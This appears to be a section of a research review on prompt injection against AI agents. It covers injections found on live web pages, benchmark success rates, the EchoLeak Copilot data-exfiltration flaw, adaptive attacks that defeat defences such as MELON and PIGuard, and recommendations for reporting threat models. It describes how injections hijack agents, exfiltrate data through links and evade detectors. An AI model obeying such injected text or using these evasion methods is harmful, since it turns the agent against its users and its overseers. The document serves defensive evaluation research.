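In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) began with pages that a deployed browser agent read between September 2025 and September 2026. Several of the researchers work at Perplexity, which makes the Comet browser. They collected 1.15 million suspicious pages, removed duplicates and had three language models judge each page twice. The models flagged 58,036 pages in at least four of the six votes, or about 150 pages a day.

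So agents in ordinary use do encounter injections. How often is unknown, because the researchers don't report how many pages the agent read. The count of 58,036 may include false alarms, since models made the judgement, and it leaves out duplicates and any pages that the first filters missed. In the archive study, the rate was lower among the 10,000 most visited domains than the average of 1 page in 124,000, so agents on popular sites would probably encounter fewer injections.

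Chen and colleagues rewrote the pages to protect privacy, discarded those that failed various checks, and kept 32,187 of these injections, with their wording unchanged, for a benchmark. They added 6,488 from an earlier benchmark. The injections often pose as policy updates or requests for verification, which a search for "ignore previous instructions" could easily miss. In about a quarter of cases, the injection and the page share no language, usually because the injection is in English and the page is in another language. Many of the people who placed the injections may have copied the text from elsewhere.

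The benchmark's labels cover the type of site, the injection's place on the page and its aim, but not who wrote the injection. This makes the attackers' access harder to judge than in the other sources.

| Source | Likely access | Skill |
|---|---|---|
| *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* | Mostly the whole site | Short commands, many of them copied |
| Google | Mostly the author's own site | Low, with many pranks and experiments |
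| Sewani | Mostly the page's code | Simple, though one gives full payment instructions |
| Unit 42, the scam page | The whole page, and a reviewer sure to read it | Many known tricks, with no sign of testing |
| Chen and colleagues | Unknown | More varied wording |

### How well do real injections work?

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* tested 100 different injections on 13 models by asking each model to summarize the pages containing them. Each model was given every page in four forms, for a total of 5,200 trials. An attack counted as a success if the model followed the injection instead of writing the summary.

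| Form of the page | Followed the injection | Failed to produce a usable answer |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| Snapshot of the page's structure | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| HTML code | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Raw response from the server | 0.2% | 25.8% |

The three smallest models followed 8% of the injections when reading plain text, the highest rate. Larger models followed 2.4 to 3.4% of the injections in plain text. Plain text loses the formatting that shows a passage was hidden, so the model has less evidence that the passage is suspicious. The low rates for HTML and raw responses are weak evidence that structure helps, because many of those pages were too long for the model to process. The snapshot is better evidence, because it caused few such failures.

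Even the plain-text rate may understate how often a model follows injections it reads. Converting a page to plain text normally discards headers and code comments, which may have removed some of the 100 injections before the model saw them. However, following an injection often did no damage; in one case, the model only switched to German.

Chen and colleagues found similarly low rates when they tried their benchmark's injections unchanged on seven models acting as agents. They then let an automated attacker revise each failed injection, for up to 64 attempts. The last column covers only goals that required the agent to change something in an application.

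| Target | Original injection | After revision, all goals | After revision, goals that change something |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 30.66% | 7.90% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 65.23% | 28.52% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.59% | 78.81% | 59.45% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.93% | 92.87% | 83.51% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 4.00% | 93.55% | 82.13% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.93% | 95.02% | 90.03% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.59% | 95.41% | 91.41% |

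Some of the increase could come from trying 64 times. Repeating the original texts that many times would succeed against GPT-5.5 in at most 1 − (1 − 0.0049)⁶⁴, or about 27%, of tasks, so revision must explain much of the 65%. Against Claude Sonnet 5, the same limit is 73%, far above the measured 31%, so the benefit of revision there is unclear.

The automated attacker could see how the agent had responded to the same page and task, and could move the injection around the page. A site owner who rehearsed on a private copy could do both if they guessed the task correctly. A commenter could revise the wording but would have much less choice about where to put the injection. The results suggest that site owners, who placed most of the injections in the archive, have so far been limited mainly by how little effort they put in.

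### EchoLeak, an attack by email

The archive contains no private mail, so it can't show what attackers send to a chosen victim. The best-known example of such an attack is EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), which affected Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions using an organization's emails and documents. Aim Labs reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025, and the fix was in place by 11 June (Willison, 2025, *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*).

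The sender needed very little access. They needed the victim's email address, good reason to think that the victim used Copilot, and a server to receive the stolen data. They didn't need an account at the organization. They also didn't need to know anything about its files, because the injection could tell Copilot to pick out the most sensitive information in its context. SecurityWeek's *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot* reports that the attack could target a particular user or organization and required no interaction from the victim. However, the victim still had to ask Copilot something that made it retrieve the email.

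Willison describes EchoLeak, an attack on Copilot, as an extended version of an attack already seen in a dozen products. In the earlier attack, an injection makes the assistant read private data and put it in the address of a link, which sends the data to the attacker's server when somebody clicks it. This works only if the assistant can read private data, reads text from an attacker and has some way to send data out. Copilot met all three conditions, and EchoLeak worked without a click.

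The difficult part was getting past Copilot's strict rules about who may see what. TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* quotes the researchers' view that an "underprivileged email" should have no connection to privileged data. Finding a way around those rules took professional security research, but Copilot is a commercial product, so a criminal with enough skill could presumably have rehearsed the attack using their own Copilot account.

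Microsoft rated the flaw critical but said nobody had exploited it in the wild, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*. Microsoft runs the service and is in the best position to check, but its statement can only cover attacks it was able to detect. A victim who never opened the email would have had little reason to report anything.

### Incidents and demonstrations

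An injection on a live website shows that somebody wanted to influence an agent, but not that any agent obeyed. News reports and company blogs often confuse such evidence with successful tests, which show that an agent can be fooled even if no criminal has tried. For example, Gibney's *An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run* describes an August 2026 experiment in which Forcepoint hid an injection in an email and gave it to a summarizing assistant that had no protections. The attack worked every time, but both the email and the assistant were Forcepoint's own.

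| Case | Who was responsible | Confirmed victims |
|---|---|---|
| Scam page aimed at AI ad reviewers | An unknown seller | Unit 42 knows of none |
| Ten injections on live sites | Mostly people who controlled the page | Sewani reports none |
| EchoLeak | Security researchers | None, according to Microsoft |
| Hijacked email summarizer | Forcepoint, in a laboratory | None, because it was a test |
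| Coding agents hijacked through GitHub comments and titles | Security researchers | None reported |
| Agent data injection | Choi and colleagues | No public record of real attacks |

None of these cases has a confirmed victim, but that is weak evidence that victims don't exist. A shopper whose agent recommends the wrong product may never find out why, and a company that discovers a theft may prefer not to disclose it. Unit 42 acknowledges that defenders can rarely see which injections succeed, so it rates an attack's severity by what the attacker intended. A web page that tells an agent to delete its database is therefore "critical" even if every agent ignores it. Unit 42's parent company and Forcepoint both sell protection against these attacks, which gives them a reason to emphasize the danger.

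### What the searches miss

The archive study reports that 99% of the injections tell the model to abandon its task, partly because the researchers searched for phrases that do exactly that. Their search would have missed a false claim about the size of a refund or a review that quietly steers a shopper to another brand, as well as most injections written in other languages or placed in images. The researchers describe their count as a lower limit and warn that it doesn't show that subtler attacks are absent.

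A careful attacker can also keep an injection out of the archive by showing it only to visitors that look like AI agents, so that the crawler records a page without it. The archive also lacks emails, private documents and pages behind a login, although an agent that works inside a user's accounts can do the most damage there. Chen and colleagues capture some of this missing content, because they started from what an agent had read and their benchmark includes shared documents and web applications. But their data come from a single agent, and they never collected injections that the first filters missed.

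Past attackers may also be a poor guide to future ones. Of the affected pages in the archive that also had a copy from a year earlier, 66% already contained an injection then, so many of the people responsible had apparently written an injection once and left it there. They had little reason to do more while few people used agents and those agents often failed at complicated tasks. Google expects both the number and the quality of attacks to grow as agents become more valuable targets and attackers use AI to automate their work. Its search ended in February 2026, too early to show how attackers have responded to the agents released since then.

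## Should a defence face the strongest attacker or the most plausible one?

Most of the injections researchers have found on real websites are short commands, many of them copied. A developer could test an agent against exactly those texts and truthfully report that almost none worked. Researchers disagree about whether that would be a good test of the agent's defences. Some want defences tested against the strongest attacker anyone can build, and others want them tested against an attacker the agent is likely to encounter.

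### The case for the strongest attacker

A static attack reuses fixed texts, while an adaptive attack changes the text to defeat the defence it faces. The difference mattered earlier in image recognition. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences newly accepted at a leading machine-learning conference and circumvented seven with attacks designed to defeat them.

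Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, argue that research on language models has overlooked this lesson. They examined 12 published defences, most with reported attack success rates near zero. The original tests had used old attack texts, or generic automated attacks that were not tailored to how the defence worked.

Their argument rests partly on Kerckhoffs's principle, which Auguste Kerckhoffs set out for military ciphers in 1883. Under this principle, only a cipher's key should need to stay secret, because an army can change a key quickly but can't easily replace the whole design once the enemy has captured a manual. For prompt injection, the principle means assuming that the attacker has read the paper describing the defence.

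Nasr and colleagues also set no limit on the attacker's computing power, because they want to know whether a defence works, not how much computation it takes to break. They accept that some systems are secure only because breaking them takes too much computation, but the amount required has to be enormous. A cipher with a 128-bit key, for example, has 2¹²⁸ (about 3.4 × 10³⁸) possible keys. A defence that a cluster of graphics processors can break in a day does not provide comparable security.

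In practice, their main attack needed very little computing power. In each round, Gemini 2.5 Pro writes eight new injections based on earlier ones, the defended agent reads them, and another model scores the results from 1 to 10. The search keeps the promising injections and stops after 800 queries. Where it succeeded, the median number of queries before the first success ranged from 13 to 110, depending on the model and defence. A stranger with a private copy of the agent could run that many queries.

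| Kind of defence | How it works | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Adds markers or instructions, or repeats the user's request | Above 95% for Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, 98% for RPO |
| Training | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% for Meta-SecAlign, 100% for StruQ and Circuit Breakers |
| Detection | Uses a separate model to screen what goes in or comes out | 71% for PIGuard, at least 90% for Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor |
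| Secret checks | Runs a hidden test that an injection should disturb | Over 80% for Data Sentinel, 95% for MELON |

Two of the 12 defences, RPO and Circuit Breakers, protect against users who want the model to break its rules, not against prompt injection. The rates also come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the defences.

Spotlighting uses markers to separate trusted text from outside text, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside text. In the most quoted result, static attacks succeeded against these defences in as few as 1% of cases and adaptive attacks in over 95%. The full results, on AgentDojo's tasks, are more mixed. Each cell gives the success rate of static attacks, then that of adaptive attacks.

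| Model | No defence | Spotlighting | Prompt Sandwiching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30%, 100% | 28%, 99% | 21%, 95% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 35%, 100% | 28%, 99% | 25%, 100% |
| Meta-SecAlign-70B | 5%, 96% | 1%, 99% | 4%, 99% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0%, 75% | 0%, 47% | 0%, 69% |

The 1% comes from a model that its developers had already trained to resist injections and that did nearly as well without Spotlighting. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, Spotlighting barely helped even against the static attack. GPT-5 Mini is the exception to the 95% claim, since Spotlighting seems to have cut adaptive success from 75% to 47%, but that is still far above the zero measured in the static test.

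Nasr and colleagues also ran a contest with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Contestants saw the user's task and the attacker's goal, typed an injection, and watched the agent's reasoning and tool calls as it ran. Nobody told them which model they faced or whether a defence protected it. The search attack succeeded in 69% of the 29 contest scenarios it tried. Contestants together succeeded in all 29, and the best person to attempt all of them succeeded in 75%.

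### The case for the plausible attacker

*Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning* (2026), which proposes a defence, objects to tests in which the attacker can change anything in the agent's surroundings. It argues that such tests help to validate a defence but overstate what attackers can do and don't reflect how the agent would perform in the real world. WASP and StakeBench restrict their attackers to posts and reviews for similar reasons.

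Overstating attackers' access can also misdirect work. A team that spends months teaching its agent to ignore pop-ups has done little for customers whose agents only read comments. Defences can also make an agent less useful to ordinary users. In tests by Nasr and colleagues, adding PIGuard to Gemini 2.5 Pro cut the share of tasks the agent completed from 74% to 39%. A company would want to know which attackers it was stopping before it accepted such a drop.

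People who build machine-learning systems to detect network break-ins have had the same argument for years. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) reports that Apruzzese and colleagues looked for real-world attackers who used gradients and could not identify any. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) adds that most defences against gradient attacks require substantial resources and bring little benefit in that field.

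Real attackers who never compute a gradient may still be as dangerous as those who do. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) assumes that a real attacker would follow much the same search, trying random changes and keeping the best. In prompt injection, an attacker may even do better without gradients. Hofer and colleagues found that their query-based attack beat their gradient-based one.

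The stronger objection is that a worst-case success rate is a poor guide to the risk of a deployment. In the contest's challenge that used MELON, contestants as a group beat every scenario, but only between 0.0% and 2.4% of submissions succeeded, depending on the model. A company can use the group result to judge whether its defence can fail, but to estimate its losses it needs something closer to the per-submission rate, adjusted for how often its agents read injections and how skilled the attackers are.

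Both sides claim realism. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) describes an attacker trained directly on the defended model as "more realistic" than a fixed list of attacks, because it tests whether the defence generalizes. The two sides are mostly talking about different powers, so they disagree less than it seems. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers knowledge, feedback and repeated attempts, but in the AgentDojo tests the attackers could still place injections only where the benchmark allowed. WASP objects to giving attackers too much write access. An attacker who can post only one comment, but can test it a hundred times first, would satisfy both sides.

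Each side also accepts part of the other's case. Nasr and colleagues think detectors are useful against unsophisticated or opportunistic attackers, which describes most of those found on the web so far. They also left out defences such as CaMeL, which make the agent plan its actions before it reads any outside text. Attacks on such defences would be certain to fail in most of their scenarios, though they say these defences suit only some tasks. On the other side, *Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning* accepts that an all-powerful attacker is useful for checking a defence.

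### Plausible attackers who adapt

Several studies from 2026 test defences against attackers who adapt but have less help. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) call the work of Nasr and colleagues a valuable worst-case stress test, but say that it often involved people and is hard to reproduce. They also describe its attacker as white-box, which is misleading for the agent tests, where the search used the agent's outputs and, where there was a detector, its confidence scores.

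The attacker in *AutoDojo* can write in at least one place the agent will read and can rent a strong language model, but doesn't know the user's request or which defence is running. The only feedback they get is how many times an injection worked, not how many times it failed. Because different users' agents will read the same text, the attacker looks for a single injection that works on as many users' requests as possible.

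Ma and colleagues tested ten defences and five models. With GPT-4o-mini, five of the defences kept the static attack's success rate near zero, but the adaptive attack succeeded more often against four of them. Against PIGuard, the success rate rose from 0% to 28.0%. That is well below the 71% that Nasr and colleagues reached on a different model with more feedback, but it is still a serious failure for a detector that had stopped every static attack. Attacks also worked much better when the user left the choice of action open, for example by telling the agent to do whatever a message asked.

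The defence that withstood adaptive attack was Progent, which checks each tool call against rules derived from the user's task. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) tested it separately in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*. A language model writes Progent's rules and can loosen them after reading tool results, so the adaptive attack disguised the harmful action as a routine, already authorized step. Standard attacks succeeded in 25.8% of cases without Progent and 4.2% with it. The adaptive attack succeeded in 2.6% of cases with Progent.

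This is encouraging but weak evidence. The agent ran on a small model, and the attack was a single handwritten template that may have made the injection less persuasive to the agent itself. In one of the three settings, no attack worked even without a defence. The researchers work for a security company that builds products on the same approach, and they say a stronger attack might succeed. Progent also reduced the share of tasks the agent completed under attack from 45.2% to 27.1%.

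*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar split. An automated attacker made more than 20,000 attempts to extract secrets from a model under nine defence configurations. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A filter written in ordinary code checked each answer before the user saw it and let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. Such a filter works well for secrets, presumably because the developer knows exactly what to look for, but nobody has a complete list of the harmful actions an agent could take.

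Studies use "adaptive" for very different attackers, however. *MINE* (2026) tested its document filter against an attacker who had full knowledge of the algorithm and settings but used a fixed design, with one planted passage at each end of the document. The attack succeeded in 4.76% of cases on one set of documents and 23.20% on another. The search attack on MELON suggests that feedback helps an attacker more than knowledge of the defence does. Using Llama-3.3-70B, it succeeded in 76% of cases without any information about the defence and in 95% with knowledge of how MELON worked. A well-informed attacker who never revises the text is a fairly easy test for a defence.

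### Which limits can a test rely on?

*Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) observes that defences which survive adaptive attacks tend to use properties that an attacker can't easily manipulate, such as where a text came from. The same idea could be used to decide which powers a test may withhold from its attacker. If a system enforces a limit, such as who may edit a page, the tester can rely on it while the enforcement works. A limit that depends on the attacker's lack of knowledge or money can disappear when somebody publishes a format or the price of a model falls, even if the defended system hasn't changed.

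| Power | Limit that something enforces | Limit that may disappear | Hard case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write access | Outsiders can't edit other people's text | Attackers haven't yet thought of using a certain field | The site's owner is hostile |
| Exposure | The agent can open only approved sites | The attacker's page ranks too low in searches | The agent reads the page by chance |
| Knowledge of the task and context | Identifiers are random and change often | Outsiders don't know a prompt or format | A supplier knows the task legitimately |
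| Access to the model | The company keeps the weights on secure servers | Attackers lack the hardware to use open weights | Somebody steals the weights |
| Feedback | The provider hides the agent's reasoning | Attackers can't interpret their failures | A rehearsal shows what a live attack would not |
| Attempts | The site blocks an account after a few posts | Rehearsals cost too much | Thousands of agents read one comment |

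The division works well for write access. No amount of skill or money lets the stranger edit the maintainer's words, so a test of the issue page can leave that power out. But if the agent follows links, the stranger can write a whole page elsewhere, where GitHub's permissions don't apply. Users can also undo the limit by pasting a stranger's text into their own request. Narisetty and colleagues point out that the defence then labels the text as trusted.

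Exposure does not fit the division well. Zhang and colleagues, whose benchmark plants false arguments in business documents, note that their attacker can't control whether or when an agent reads the material. Often nothing enforces this limit, and no leak or price cut would remove it, because exposure is mostly a matter of luck. A tester can make exposure certain in the test and estimate its real frequency separately, as in the equation for harm.

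Kerckhoffs's principle also lets the defender keep a key secret, which makes it easier to decide what an attacker can be assumed to know. A random identifier that changes every session works like a key, because an attacker who learns one can't use it to predict the next. MELON instead relies on attackers not knowing part of its design. It runs the agent a second time with a dummy request to summarize, and raises an alarm if the same tool calls appear. Anyone who reads the paper knows this, and the search attack soon found injections that told the agent to act harmlessly if it was only summarizing.

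Stolen weights are harder to recover from than a stolen identifier. A company can issue new identifiers in seconds, but it can't recall a copied model and would have to train a different one. Because the company's security measures protect the weights, researchers may reasonably assume that outsiders lack them. They should still state this assumption, because a theft would immediately invalidate every result that depends on it.

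#### When attackers get cheaper help

A more capable attacker gets more out of each attempt, so a cap on attempts does not limit all attackers equally. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) tested different Gemini models as attackers, organized as eight pairs of agents that shared notes and their best injections. The table gives the share of 100 scenarios in which the defending model resisted the first 150 queries.

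| Defending model | Gemini 3.6 Flash attacking | Gemini 3.8 Flash attacking | Gemini 4 Argon attacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 79% | 70% | 31% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 76% | 73% | 34% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100% | 100% | 87% |
| Kimi K3 | 9% | 7% | 5% |

A tester who used only the weaker attackers would have concluded that Argon was immune. With Argon as the attacker, attacks succeeded in 13% of the scenarios within 150 queries and 34% within the full budget of up to 320. A criminal limited to a weaker model this year may be able to rent one as good as Argon next year for no more money, so a cap on queries doesn't keep the attacker's strength fixed for long.

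Practice also helped the attacker. When Argon attacked Gemini 3.8 Flash with no stored strategies, 35% of scenarios normally remained unbroken. That fell to 5% when Argon could save what had worked and reuse it on later scenarios. Hiding the defender's reasoning from the attacker had a smaller effect. With Gemini 3.8 Flash as the attacker, it raised resistance from 61% to 73% when the same model defended, and from 92% to 100% when Argon defended. OpenAI shows the reasoning to its internal attacker but not to outsiders, which gives the internal attacker a real advantage, though these figures suggest it is not overwhelming.

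These figures don't estimate the risk of using Gemini. Kurakin and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, switched off the defences that surround the model. They also chose harmless goals, such as logging someone's blood pressure during a tutoring task, which a model is less likely to refuse. In a smaller test on AgentDojo, with Gemini 3.6 Flash's surrounding defences switched on and an open-weight model as the attacker, the method succeeded in only 6 of 80 scenarios within 25 queries.

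#### When enforcement doesn't fit

Enforced limits on the agent itself can fail too. Progent was designed for agents that call named tools, such as one that sends an email, but many coding agents write free-form commands instead. *INFUSE* (2026) adapted Progent and a control modelled on CaMeL to such an agent and tested five models on the same 200 combinations of attack and task. Neither control measurably improved security, though the researchers limit that conclusion to their own adaptations. This is probably because one command can do almost anything, so rules loose enough for programming also allow many attacks. The maintainer's agent may well write free-form commands too.

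The division still gives a usable rule, which is that a defence should face an attacker with every power except those blocked by something outside the attacker's control. On the issue page, this attacker can write one comment, knows how the defence works, and can practise on the same product with the best model available to buy. They can't draw pop-ups or read the agent's hidden reasoning. A company estimating its losses would also need the probability that such an attacker exists, which the rule doesn't provide.

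### One agent, several attackers

A tester can try more than one attacker against the same agent. *DoomArena* (Boisvert, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes software that adds attackers to existing agent tests. The tester specifies the component the attacker controls, the attack and what counts as success. The component could be the user, a product catalogue or an advertisement on a web page. Changing the attacker takes a few lines of code, and the agent and its tasks can stay the same.

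The paper's headline example doesn't use this. Attacks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded in 2.7% of cases when the user was malicious and in 39.1% when the catalogue was. But the user attack was meant to get unauthorized compensation from an airline's agent, while the catalogue attack was meant to get personal data from a shop's agent, and the two agents worked differently. With GPT-4o, the rates were 29.3% and 34.8%, so most of the gap disappears.

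The tests on a copy of Reddit are more informative because every attacker faced the same 114 tasks. Each attacker bought advertising space and hid instructions that an agent would read but a person wouldn't see.

| What the attacker bought | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| A banner | 80.7% | 60.5% |
| A pop-up | 97.4% | 88.5% |
| Both | 98.2% | 96.4% |

Pop-ups succeeded more often than banners, and adding a banner to a pop-up helped only a little. The models are from 2024, so the rates are out of date. The pattern also depended on the site. In a copy of an online shop, the pop-up succeeded against Claude in only 42.7% of tasks.

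*DoomArena* also includes a sketch of an attacker who writes product reviews. A tester could build on it to compare the same injection in a review and in the site's own page, which studies of web agents have not yet done.

Testing several attackers can also change which model looks safest. Claude resisted the malicious user much better than GPT-4o but did slightly worse against the malicious catalogue. An airline worried about dishonest customers could reasonably have chosen a different model from a shopper worried about dishonest sellers.

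### What should a study report?

Narisetty and colleagues remark that disagreements about how well defences work are often disagreements about the threat model. Better reporting of threat models would settle some of them. *AgentSecBench* (2026), for example, lists what its attacker can write (retrieved content and tool outputs) and what they can't edit (the system prompt, the defence and the code that scores the test). *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) goes further by describing what its adaptive attacker knows. The attacker knows the defence's inputs, prompts and decision rules but not its weights, and sees the defence's explanations after each try.

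The people who build a benchmark may also know more than the attacker they simulate. Gong and colleagues therefore separate what they could see from what they gave the model that wrote the injections. Other studies should do the same, because an injection can benefit from information no attacker would have, even if the study's threat model doesn't include that information.

The table shows what a complete statement could look like for an invented test of the maintainer's agent.

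| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Write access | One comment on an existing issue, and no other pages |
| Exposure | Certain, because the test starts at the issue |
| Knowledge of the task | The user wants the issue fixed, but the exact request is unknown |
| Knowledge of the defence | Its full design, but not its random identifiers |
| Access to the model | Black-box, through the product on general sale |
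| Feedback | In rehearsal, whatever the product shows its user; afterwards, only the public reply |
| Attempts | 500 rehearsals, then one live comment |
| The attacker's own resources | The model that writes the injections, and what the search cost |
| Success | The project's access key reaches the attacker, with diversion reported separately |
| Cost of the defence | Ordinary tasks completed with and without it |

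A study should report the success rate as carefully as it chooses the attacker. It should give the rate after one attempt and after several larger numbers of attempts, and say whether it is a share of attempts or of scenarios. It should also give the undefended rate for the same cases, since a defence can look excellent because the underlying model already resists the attack. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compares defences by the most successful static attack and the most successful adaptive attack on each. This is better than using an average, which a tester can lower by adding attacks that never work.
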